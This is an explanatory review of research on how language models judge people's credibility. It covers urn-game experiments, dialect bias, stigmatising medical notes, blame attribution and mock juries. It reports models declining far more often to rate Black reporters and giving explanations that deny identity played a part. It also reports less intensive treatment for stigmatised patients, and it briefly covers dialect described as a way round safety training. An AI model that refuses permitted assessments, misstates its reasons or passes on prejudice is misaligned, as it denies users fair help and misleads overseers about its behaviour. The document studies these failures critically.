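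So it would be wrong to say that chatbots in general ignore Black people. When models assessed reporters, they almost everywhere trusted Black reporters at least as much as white ones. This doesn't seem to result from which sessions ended in a decline. Arnold and colleagues calculated how far such selection could have distorted Luna's results, and its extra trust in Black reporters stayed positive even under the least favourable assumption. Opus also showed extra trust, and none of its sessions ended in a decline.

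In a single round the models had no way to learn that the true reliability was 0.8, so an estimate above 0.8 is not necessarily a credibility excess. Given what they knew, 0.7 or 0.9 would have been defensible for any reporter. An estimate of 0.5 is much harder to defend, because it amounts to assuming that a stranger with no reason to lie is as likely to misreport a chip as to report it correctly. The prompt may have encouraged that answer somewhat, since each report came with a hedge ("for what it's worth") and the instructions defined 0.5 as no information. When Arnold and colleagues removed the definition, the model declined less often, but still did so for 27 per cent of Black reporters and 3 per cent of white ones.

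They also argue that more reasoning makes the problem worse, but the results vary by model. With more reasoning, the racial gap in Luna's declines nearly doubled, and Sonnet's overall decline rate rose from 8 to 23 per cent. But Terra's overall rate fell from 39 to 33 per cent, and Luna's barely changed.

### Words and explanations

Almost any description, including left-handedness, made declines more likely. Race words usually had a larger effect. Among single words, "Indigenous" led to the most declines from Luna at high effort, at 67 per cent.

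The models also had to explain their answers. Luna's explanations mentioned identity in 65 per cent of its declines for "Black" but only 3 per cent of its declines for "Indigenous". Arnold and colleagues also ran the OpenAI models in Spanish, in another 2,760 sessions. The Spanish explanations mentioned identity in 70 per cent of declines for *afrodescendiente* (of African descent) and 37 per cent for *indígena*, but in none for *negro*, the ordinary translation of "Black". Arnold and colleagues conclude that models apply their fairness rules to particular words instead of to groups of people.

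That conclusion is plausible, but these percentages describe what models wrote about their declines, and the results for "Indigenous" show that a model can decline very often without mentioning identity. The explanations are also poor evidence of what caused the answers. Luna gave a Black male professor 0.5 and wrote that race, gender and profession played no part in the rating. Opus gave a white participant 0.9, writing that it had no track record for them and no reason to discount their word. Other models gave much the same reasons for ratings almost anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Comparing how often models decline for two words that name the same group would be a stronger test than comparing their explanations.

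### Remedies that failed and one that worked

A developer who noticed the problem would probably start by changing the instructions. Arnold and colleagues added the warning "Their reports are not always accurate" to the instructions for Luna at low effort. When Luna assessed reporters, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but its rate of declining rose from 34 to 72 per cent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 per cent for white reporters, widening the racial gap from 21 to 35 percentage points. They then told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. It declined for 63 to 93 per cent of every group, including participants with no description.

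What helped was a longer game in which the model could find out whether it had been right. The same participant made a report in each of twelve rounds, and the model received a score for its stated reliability:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. Scoring alone mostly made things worse. A model that always states 0.5 always scores 0.75, while one that states 0.8 scores only 0.36 if the report is false. Declining is the safe choice for a model that never learns the outcome. Luna at low effort declined in at least 97 per cent of first rounds and stayed at 0.5 throughout. Sonnet and Terra also declined most of the time, but Haiku declined less than before.

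When the software revealed the participant's chip after each round, Luna's trust still began near 0.5 for everybody but rose to 0.76 as evidence accumulated. It followed Laplace's rule, a standard formula that estimates reliability as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* true reports in *n* rounds. Black and white reporters with identical records received almost the same trust in every round. Opus started at 0.90 for the Black reporter and 0.82 for the white one, then revised both until they were almost equal. In at least four of the five configurations that played this version, the gap between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 in the final rounds.

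Arnold and colleagues conclude that institutions work in cases where instructions don't. Elizabeth Anderson has argued something similar about people. According to Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* (2012), Anderson thinks some epistemic harms must be corrected through collective policy, and that making individual hearers more virtuous won't be enough.

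The remedy has two limits. Several models at first achieved equality by ignoring everyone's reports, which helps nobody. The remedy also requires reports that someone can check. A content moderator could give a model the outcomes of a user's earlier complaints, but a patient who arrives with chest pain has no record of twelve verified reports.

### Whether post-training causes the declines

Arnold and colleagues attribute the refusals to alignment, meaning post-training that teaches models not to judge people by race or gender. A model can follow this rule by considering the report and ignoring the description of the person who made it, or by refusing to assess that person at all. They think refusing is easier to learn, and safer for the model, because a refusal never looks like a prejudiced judgement.

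This explains the odd combination of more declines and more trust better than learned prejudice does. It also fits Haq and Saldías' finding that a stated Black identity made models refuse more tasks. But Arnold and colleagues tested only finished models. Irrelevant details like left-handedness also raised declines, so part of the effect may be a general reluctance to judge someone on any personal detail. It is also unclear why post-training by the same company would produce opposite patterns in Luna and Terra.

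In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did compare a model, Meta's open Llama 3 70B, before and after post-training, though on a different task. They asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would link "black" to the negative or threatening word about half the time. Llama did so 64 per cent of the time before post-training and 91 per cent afterwards. When they asked it directly whether it agreed with such associations, its rate of agreement fell from 50 per cent before post-training to 8 per cent afterwards.

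Their explanation is that the post-trained model treats "black" as a colour, so its training against racism isn't activated. When they altered the internal activity of a smaller version of Llama so that it represented the words as races, the biased pairings fell from 97 to 71 per cent. But many revolvers are black, so pairing the colour with the gun may have nothing to do with Black people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which can't be colours, only 38.5 per cent of the pairings were biased, a tilt in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that post-training increases racial prejudice, but reasonable evidence that a post-trained model responds differently when race is unmistakable, as it was in all of Arnold and colleagues' descriptions.

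Running the urn game on both versions of an open model could settle the question. For now, post-training is the best available explanation for Luna's declines. If it is correct, cleaning prejudice out of the training data would probably do little to prevent them.

### Whether a deficit without prejudice is testimonial injustice

A Black reporter whom Luna ignores gets less credibility than a white reporter with the same evidence because of the description of race. This meets most of Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice, but not the requirement of prejudice. Fricker writes that the "ethical poison" has to come from the hearer's judgement, and Luna's judgements of Black reporters, when it makes them, are favourable. Arnold and colleagues say that the deficit comes from correcting for prejudice.

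The twelve-round game further weakens the case for calling this prejudice, because the racial gap gave way to counterevidence once the models had information on how reliable each reporter was. On her account, Luna's declines look more like the ethicist's careless web search than the verdict on Tom Robinson. But she adds that her restriction is largely a matter of terminology, and that anyone who disagrees may call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

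There is still good reason not to treat the declines as harmless mistakes. *Addressing testimonial injustice* (2012) argues that being ignored and being rejected are different injustices. Someone whose report is rejected has at least been heard and can ask what was wrong with it, while someone Luna ignores gets a statement about impartiality, which leaves little to argue with. On a structural account like Anderson's, Luna's declines are a fairly strong candidate for injustice because they affect a group that already struggles to be believed and result from choices a developer could have made differently. Terra's declines affect white reporters more, so they are a much weaker candidate, even though the mechanism may be the same.

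### From urns to ordinary use

People rarely ask chatbots about chips in urns or introduce themselves with descriptions such as "a Black male professor". Real reports also contain details that a model can check for plausibility, such as whether symptoms fit together. The urn game provides little other information, so the description may have had more influence than it would in a real conversation. Chatbots also rarely have to rate someone's reliability with a number, and one that declines to do so might still give weight to the person's account in its advice.

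Still, the urn game resembles some real uses of models. Medical notes, police reports and personnel files often state a person's race or age before recording what the person said, and companies want models to summarise or rank such documents. If a model gave the person's account no weight, the reader might never know. The urn game shows that a current model can do this, but gives little indication of how often it happens. It also can't show whether models are worse than people, since Arnold and colleagues are still preparing a version with human players.

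### Trust in spiritual and scientific sources

A good record helped reporters in the urn game, where the record and the new report concerned the same kind of event. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested how far a record carries over to other subjects, as part of three studies comparing spiritual with scientific testimony. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a version of Llama.

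In the study of track records, two men in an invented village forecast the level of a river for twenty weeks. One is right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorses natural or spiritual explanations of local events, such as a summer fever that might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence, on a scale of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it. His endorsement added at most 6 points to spiritual explanations. Llama used the record for new river forecasts and almost nothing else. A remedy based on track records may therefore need a separate record for each subject.

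Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. When he said that a river spirit told him the level, rather than that he read a marked post in the water, the advantage his word had on natural explanations fell by 5 to 18 points in every model and disappeared in GPT-5. This looks more like a credibility deficit than anything in the urn game, because the models discount a source for his beliefs even though his record is the same. But it isn't clearly unjust, since a man who credits spirits with his forecasts may well be a worse judge of what causes fevers, however good he is at predicting the river. Guan also tested a secular version, in which the man credits an "intuitive sense" of the river. Two models penalised this about as much as the spirit, which suggests that they discount any method nobody can check. Three penalised the spirit more, and in those models religious belief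 itself seems to lower a speaker's credibility.

To test whether the models simply treated spirits as too implausible for anyone's word to matter, Guan had them answer as lifelong residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. Spiritual explanations became much more credible, but four of the five models that had carried the record over to natural causes still gave it less weight for spiritual ones.

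The other two studies compared models with people. In one, participants in 24 countries had rated vague New Age statements on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.34 when the statement came from a physicist and 3.69 when it came from a spiritual leader. Guan had the models rate the same statements, both as themselves and in the role of 301 of the participants, which made twelve combinations. The spiritual leader was more credible in ten of them, and the two sources were about equal in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, the scientist was more credible in ten combinations. There were only two statements of each kind, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but a general deference to scientists can't explain the reversal. The models seem to give more credibility to sources whose language fits their role, which could disadvantage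 people who don't talk as expected for their job, such as a nurse who talks like a mechanic.

In the remaining study, people's confidence in a religious belief fell by 0.61 points out of seven, and in a scientific belief by 1.13, after a trusted expert admitted that how something works is "a mystery". Models simulating the same people lost 1.01 to 1.58 points of confidence in science but hardly any in religion. This could come from post-training that teaches respect for religion, or from religious writing that treats mystery as appropriate. Guan can't separate the two explanations, but notes that the models gave religious beliefs low credence when answering as themselves, so they weren't generally reluctant to doubt religion.

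### Who gets the blame

Researchers have also asked models to judge disputes between people, which is closer to how many people use chatbots. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each post in four versions, with the narrator and the other person each male or female, and had four models decide whether the narrator was to blame.

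Switching a person's gender changed the verdict in 5 to 19 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and 64 to 73 per cent of those changes favoured the woman. Female narrators had 9 to 52 per cent lower odds of being blamed than male narrators. The other person's gender had a much larger effect, as making that person a woman multiplied the narrator's odds of being blamed by 2.7 to 9.2.

Those odds ratios make the effect sound larger than it is. After subtracting the verdict changes that went against women, the net shift across all comparisons was between 1.7 and 5.2 per cent. Many of the conflicts were between romantic partners, where changing one person's gender turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one or the reverse. Romance accounts for only some of the effect, because among 6,855 posts that clearly weren't about romance, a female counterpart still multiplied the odds of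 blame by about 2.1 to 4.2.

The narrator is the only person who gives testimony in these posts. If models treated women's accounts of their own conduct as less credible, they should have blamed female narrators more, but they blamed them somewhat less. This is only indirect evidence about credibility, because a model can treat a story as entirely true and still excuse the narrator. Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other person on seven qualities. Women scored slightly higher on reasonableness and sympathy, but the seven qualities did not include honesty or reliability.

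Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, did ask about credibility, in a setting close to Tom Robinson's trial. They gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial from an earlier experiment with human mock jurors. They varied the defendant's race (Black or white), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). They collected 32 responses per model for each of the 24 versions, a total of 2,304 verdicts.

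The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black ones, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. The models also rated white defendants as slightly less credible, which statistically accounted for part of the racial difference. Claude showed no significant racial difference in its estimates of guilt. The models convicted in 21 per cent of cases and the human jurors in 49 per cent, although the models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher (about 64 per cent compared with 59).

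Post-training may also have caused this, but the evidence is mixed. The models reported more worry about appearing racist when the defendant was Black, but that worry didn't explain the verdicts in the main analysis. The human jurors had also been harsher on white defendants, so the models may have learned a pattern that is common in recent writing about sexual assault. All three models are now old, and a mock trial can't show which defendants were telling the truth.

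The results for accusers are less reassuring. Raising the number of accusers from one to five multiplied the odds of conviction by 18, and the models rated the accuser as more credible when there were others. Several independent accusations are real evidence, even if courts often exclude them, but a lone accuser is much less likely to be believed. The odds of conviction were also 1.6 times as high after a delay of 5 years as after 35, apparently because the models treated older memories as less reliable. Delay had little effect on the human jurors. The experiment didn't vary the accuser's race or status, so it can't show whether the models would rate some accusers as less credible because of who they are.

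Models also favoured marginalised speakers in a test with lower stakes. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that models refused joke requests up to 67.5 per cent more often when the speaker belonged to a privileged group, and rated identical jokes from such speakers as more malicious. The models rarely chose the "unsure" option, which suggests that Luna's readiness to decline depends on the task as well as the model. The prompts in the joke, jury, blame and urn experiments all made the person's identity obvious, so any training against bias could have affected the results.

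## How dialect and words of doubt change a model's judgement of a person

Ordinary writing contains subtler cues than a stated race or gender. Many readers will infer that somebody who writes in African American Language is Black, even if the writer doesn't say so. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain is warning the next reader to be sceptical, often without giving a reason. If post-training mostly teaches models to be careful when someone mentions race, it may not change how they respond to either cue.

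### The matched-guise test

Linguists study prejudice against dialects by playing listeners recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. They call this a matched-guise test, and in its strictest version one person makes both recordings, so that only the dialect differs. In one experiment, listeners found a Black speaker less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in African American Language rather than mainstream English. This is close to Fricker's basic case, because the listeners were judging somebody's account of events.

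Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each with a translation into mainstream English. They put one version at a time into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words. For a word *x*, the comparison is:

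association of *x* with the dialect = log [*P*(*x* | dialect version) / *P*(*x* | mainstream version)]

A positive value means that the model assigns the word a higher probability after the dialect version. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after the dialect version and 0.002 after the mainstream one, the association is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The prompts never mentioned race. Speakers of different dialects often write about different things, so Hofmann and colleagues also compared tweets that weren't translations of each other. The results were similar.

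Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives language models link with African American English, using words from a series of surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans picked adjectives to describe ethnic groups. Three older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, had "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" among the five words they linked most strongly with the dialect. Those words were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' words were less favourable than those people chose in the 1930s. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

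Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs and judged them to have lower IQs. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American Language and 62.1 per cent when it was in mainstream English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time for African American Language and 22.8 per cent for mainstream English.

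Only the gaps between these percentages are informative. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, so a conviction rate above 60 per cent mainly shows that the models were completing a sentence rather than weighing evidence. Three-quarters of the conviction results also came from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which date from 2019 and would not be used as chatbots today. The gap appeared in each model separately, including GPT-4, though the version tested was from June 2023.

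A harsher verdict is also different from disbelief. Tom Robinson denied the crime and the jury didn't believe him, but the defendants in these trials made no relevant claims. The results on intelligence bear more directly on credibility, because a hearer who thinks somebody is stupid has a reason, though a bad one, to doubt that they know what they are talking about.

Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to bring out the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text containing random errors, and found that neither bad spelling nor informal writing accounted for the stereotypes.

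Post-training seems to have changed the models' associations only when a prompt mentioned race. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the people who write training examples know about open racism and guard against it, but don't think to include examples that teach a model to treat two dialects alike. This is plausible, although GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

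### Rating two tweets together

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three newer models, all post-trained: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposed pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity. Each prompt contained either one tweet or both versions, and either named the dialects or left them unnamed.

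Kondapally and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated one unlabelled tweet at a time, they favoured the mainstream version on almost every trait, usually by a small or medium amount. The gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation, but below 0.2 in every model for determination.

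Most gaps widened when the models rated both versions together. DeepSeek's gaps grew by an average of 52 per cent and exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, up from 8. The table gives the average paired ratings for six of the traits, with the mainstream version first.

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Small GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
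| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

One row doesn't fit the pattern because it shows the small GPT-4 rating the mainstream tweets as less coherent, which contradicts Kondapally and colleagues' own description of the results. They may have copied a number wrongly. For the same model's aggression scores, they report a mean of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The general pattern is consistent enough that a few such errors wouldn't change it, but single entries may be unreliable.

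Comparison might widen the gaps because the two tweets mean the same thing, so a model scoring them together has little except the dialect to tell them apart. But the model was also asked to score "this content" when it saw a single tweet, and to give scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2" when it saw a pair. Some of the increase may therefore come from judging people instead of text. If so, the paired ratings are more relevant to testimonial injustice, but they don't show that comparison alone makes a model more prejudiced.

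Employers already use models to rank applicants. On this evidence, they would do better to have the model score each applicant's statement separately, although some of the gap would remain.

Naming the dialects had a less uniform effect. It widened the gaps for DeepSeek and the small GPT-4 in the paired ratings, but narrowed them for Llama and DeepSeek when the models were given one tweet at a time. Kondapally and colleagues present the wider gaps as contrary to the earlier finding that models are more favourable when race is explicit. The two results are compatible, though, because the earlier prompts named a group of people and these named a way of writing. A model might have learned to praise African Americans without learning to judge their dialect fairly.

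Only some of the 12 traits are relevant to whether a model would treat someone as credible. Intelligence and stupidity are the most relevant, since they concern a speaker's competence. Articulation and incoherence matter too, because people often distrust an account they find hard to follow. Politeness, aggression and laziness have much less to do with whether a person is right about what they saw. None of the traits measures honesty, so a model could rate a speaker of the dialect as fully sincere and still give these scores. In the hospital notes, similarly, the racial gap was larger for doubts about competence than for doubts about sincerity.

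Even the relevant scores can be interpreted in more than one way. One tweet in the collection ends "nite nite" and has almost no punctuation, while its mainstream translation has ordinary spelling and full stops. One model scored the original 5 for incoherence and the translation 2, but gave both 3 for intelligence. The translator had tidied the tweet as well as changing its dialect, so a model that rates the original as less articulate may be describing its style. That explanation doesn't account for the lower average scores for intelligence.

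Besides Cohen's *d*, Kondapally and colleagues report the average size of the score gap within each pair, ignoring its direction, and treat any value above zero as evidence of bias. But random variation in a model's scores for the same tweet would make this value positive even without bias. Llama's repeated ratings were very inconsistent, so its large values on this measure are weak evidence of bias. Cohen's *d* is more reliable here because random differences in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

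Kondapally and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama. The first was fine-tuning, a short round of extra training to make the model give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the mainstream version. They list intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved in their introduction, but among those that got worse in their results section. The clearest improvement was in incoherence when the model rated tweets one at a time. For the paired ratings, they report in the results section that gaps widened on 8 of the 12 traits, including all four that bear on competence.

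The second remedy was an instruction not to let dialect influence the scores. This reduced some gaps and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect varied from run to run. The fine-tuning result is more discouraging because the model had been trained to give equal scores on very similar tweets. If that training doesn't reliably carry over from single tweets to pairs, it is unlikely to carry over to medical complaints or witness statements.

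### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

A prejudice triggered by dialect does not necessarily make a model less willing to help. Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the models to complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, each in a short sentence. In some requests, the user briefly described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the rest, he gave no description, and the instruction was in plain English, African American Language or Singlish, the English of everyday conversation in Singapore.

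Qwen never refused. The table gives Gemma's refusal rates, each based on 2,201 requests.

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Plain English, no description | 4.5% |
| African American Language, no description | 5.4% |
| Singlish, no description | 0.8% |
| User states he is white | 20.7% |
| User states he is Black | 28.9% |
| User states he is Singaporean | 18.8% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safety training. The table supports this for Singlish but not for African American Language, which led to slightly more refusals than plain English did. African American Language led to fewer refusals only when compared with requests in which the user introduced himself and stated his race. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of stating his race from the effect of introducing himself, and a white user who introduced himself also met far more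 refusals than a user who didn't.

The description itself accounts for about 16 percentage points, and being Black instead of white accounts for another 8. In Arnold and colleagues' urn game, even left-handedness also made models decline more often. The racial gap still matters. It remained when Haq and Saldías looked only at the 706 sentence openings that Gemma completed in some conditions and refused in others.

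Only 38 of these 1,743 "refusals" were outright refusals. Almost 98 per cent were requests for more context or for the rest of the prompt, which is understandable when the user had supplied an opening such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". It is odd, though, that the same opening should need more explanation when the user is Black. Haq and Saldías reasonably call this an extra burden on the user, but it isn't disbelief, because the user had reported only his race, sex and job.

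Answers to dialect requests were also less "sanitised", with slightly more negative descriptions of people. They differed from the answers for white users by 0.006 for African American Language and 0.016 for Singlish, on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences this small are unlikely to matter much to an individual user.

The three studies are compatible because they measured different things. A receptionist might think a caller with a strong accent is stupid but still answer all their questions, and might be so anxious about offending a caller who mentions being Black that they keep asking for unnecessary details. Hofmann and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues looked for something like the low opinion, and Haq and Saldías looked for something like the anxiety. Post-training that reacts to mentions of race but overlooks dialect could produce both.

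This explanation is still a guess. Nobody ran all the tests on the same models, and none of the models is among today's strongest. The refusal study also used only one prompt in African American Language, an artificial one that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

More importantly for testimonial injustice, none of these studies asked a model to judge whether a speaker's claim was credible. Reward models' scores can't answer that question, because they penalise the dialect inconsistently. A version of the urn game could test it fairly easily. The participant would announce the colour of the chip in either dialect, with no description, and the model would rate the participant's reliability as before. The evidence so far shows that some models rate what speakers of African American Language write less favourably. It is reasonable to suspect, though nobody has shown, that these models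 would also rate the speakers' claims as less credible.

### Words of doubt in medical notes

In medicine, a model often receives a patient's report through a clinician's note, which it uses to advise on treatment. In 2026, researchers tested whether the clinician's choice of words affects that advice.

One study used notes about invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Each condition had a neutral note and versions containing up to 21 stigmatising sentences of three types. Some cast doubt on the patient's account with words such as "claims" or "insists". Others blamed the patient for missing appointments or not taking medicine. The rest maligned the patient's character with unflattering details. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient's girlfriend is by his side, but in the stigmatising version she is lying on the bed with her shoes on. That version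 also quotes the patient as having pain "all up in my arms and legs", which adds a hint of dialect.

The researchers gave the notes to nine models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model for treatment decisions and scored these by how intensively the model would manage the patient. They also had each model answer a questionnaire about attitudes to the patient as if it were the clinician.

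All nine models recommended less intensive treatment when the note contained stigmatising language, though some barely changed their decisions for some conditions. A single stigmatising sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and each increase in the number of sentences made it larger. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their decisions most, and GLM-5 least. Attitudes towards the patient worsened in every model and for every condition.

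Doubt lowered the treatment scores most, followed closely by blame and maligning. Blame did the most harm to attitudes, and doubt did the least. This is roughly what one would expect if doubt affects credibility. A clinician can have nothing against a patient and still withhold treatment because they don't believe the symptoms are real, as may have happened with Kathy.

The wording affected treatment most for fibromyalgia. Since tests for it typically find nothing, a model that discounts the patient's report has little else to go on. The wording affected treatment least for sickle cell disease. The researchers suggest that standard rules for managing sickle cell pain somewhat limited the effect, although attitudes worsened most for this condition.

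The researchers also varied the patients' race, gender, age, name and sexual orientation. They compared the effects on treatment decisions using Cramér's *V*, which measures how strongly one set of categories predicts another, and the effects on attitudes using the share of variation each factor explained. By both measures, the wording mattered far more than any demographic detail. They conclude that bias in medical AI is moving from open prejudice to subtler forms.

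The comparison isn't quite fair, since changing a patient's race takes one word, while the stigmatising language ran to as many as 21 sentences. Demographic effects can also disappear when researchers pool results from models that err in opposite directions, as Luna and Terra did in the urn game. But the basic finding is credible, because current models have been trained a good deal against treating people differently by race and much less against believing a doctor who doubts a patient.

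Black patients also gain little if a model responds to "claims" in the same way for everybody, because clinicians in the large hospital study wrote undermining phrases more often about them. At the study's rates, and if the phrases occurred independently, a file of 50 notes would have about a 42 per cent chance of containing at least one for a Black patient and 30 per cent for a White patient. Both figures are probably too high, because real phrases cluster in the files of particular patients. Still, a model that reads a whole file is much more likely to encounter a phrase like this than one that reads a single note, and it will encounter more of them about Black patients. An auditor who only swapped the patient's race in a fixed note would miss this difference.

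### When a doctor's doubt is evidence

A defender of the models could reply that they are right to take a clinician's doubt into account, because the clinician, unlike the model, has met the patient. If experienced clinicians can sometimes tell when a patient is exaggerating, the word "claims" summarises something they observed, and a careful reader should use it. Another person's doubt can be part of the evidence for how far to believe someone.

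The reply is correct in principle, and an invented example shows how much a word of doubt can matter. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 White patients describe their symptoms accurately, and that a clinician writes "claims" about 1 per cent of the accurate patients and 5 per cent of the inaccurate ones. The word then describes 9 accurate patients and 5 inaccurate ones, so a reader who sees it should lower the estimated chance that the patient is accurate from 90 to 64 per cent. A reader who ignored the word would give these patients more credibility than the evidence warrants.

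Now suppose that 1,000 Black patients are equally accurate, but prejudice makes the clinician write "claims" about 2 per cent of the accurate ones. The clinician then uses the word about 18 accurate patients and 5 inaccurate ones, so 78 per cent of the Black patients described this way are accurate. A model that uses 64 per cent for everyone gives White patients the correct credibility and Black patients a deficit of 14 points. It passes on the clinician's prejudice even though it treats the word the same way for both groups. To be fair to both, it would need to account for how readily clinicians use the word about each.

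The experiment can't show whether the models gave the doubts too much weight, because the patients are invented and there is no fact about whether they were telling the truth. Less intensive treatment also isn't always worse. A sensible doctor might well refuse the knee MRI that the patient with obesity wants, though undertreating a sickle cell crisis is much harder to defend.

The neutral notes also change more than the words of doubt. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the doctor states as fact that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, whereas in the stigmatising version the patient "claims" this. The doctor's confirmation matters because the patient wants a referral for a liver transplant. The researchers describe the clinical facts as identical in both versions. The laboratory results are identical, but the sickle cell patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed in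 the neutral note and "frequently overuses" it in the stigmatising one. Some of the difference in treatment could therefore come from losing a doctor's endorsement or from a change in the facts. A third version, in which the patient "reports" each thing, would separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of doubt.

These weaknesses are real, but they can't justify the whole effect. The fact that a man's girlfriend is wearing shoes on the bed, or that he was with friends outside McDonald's, is not evidence about his pain. Disparaging details like these lowered the treatment scores nearly as much as words of doubt did. They should have had very little effect if the models were only making sensible use of a colleague's observations. A good part of the models' response was therefore probably a mistake, even if some of their response to the word "claims" was not.

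A model may also count the same evidence twice. A clinician may write "insists" because the patient has missed appointments, and also record the missed appointments. A model that lowers the patient's credibility once for the appointments and again for the verb has been misled, even if the clinician's reasoning was sound. This double counting probably gets worse as the clinician writes more sentences in this tone, which would fit the larger shifts in longer stigmatising notes.

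### Reasoning longer and rewriting the note

The researchers tested two remedies on the model that had done worst for each condition. One was to have the model reason step by step before deciding. This reduced the effect of the stigmatising language but didn't remove it, and it helped less when there were many such sentences. For Gemini in the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost vanished at the highest number of these sentences. In the main experiment, all nine models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so models that reason at length by default may do somewhat better than the headline results suggest.

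The other remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from that version. This worked less well than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the model's attitudes much. The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them.

It seems at least as likely that this remedy failed because the instructions required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. If a note records that a patient "claims" to follow a diet, an honest rewriter can change this to "reports", but can't state that he follows it, as the neutral note does. It also can't give the reason for a missed appointment if the clinician left it out. Even a perfect rewriter would therefore fall short of the neutral note, so the remedy's failure doesn't prove that the model overlooked the stigmatising words.

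In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 77,000 examples from intensive care to measure how well models recognise such language. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026), a team led by the nurse scientist Teenu Xavier found that models show promise at this task, but that their accuracy depends heavily on model size, temperature, prompt wording and note type.

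A model that recognises words of doubt reasonably well could be more useful before a clinician saves the note than after, because the clinician knows whether they wrote "claims" out of habit or because of something they observed. They can change a habitual "claims" to "reports". If they did observe something, such as the patient's account changing between two visits, they can record it so that later readers can judge it for themselves.

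## What chatbots and image generators say and show about marginalised groups

When a chatbot drafts a lawyer's argument or an image generator draws a judge, the output usually isn't based on anyone's testimony. It can still harm people who testify later by making others less willing to believe them. Researchers have found many stereotypes in such output, and some call the result testimonial injustice. A set of pictures with hardly any women judges is stereotyped, but it causes a credibility deficit only if people who have seen it then give less weight to what women say.

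### Answers about sexual offences

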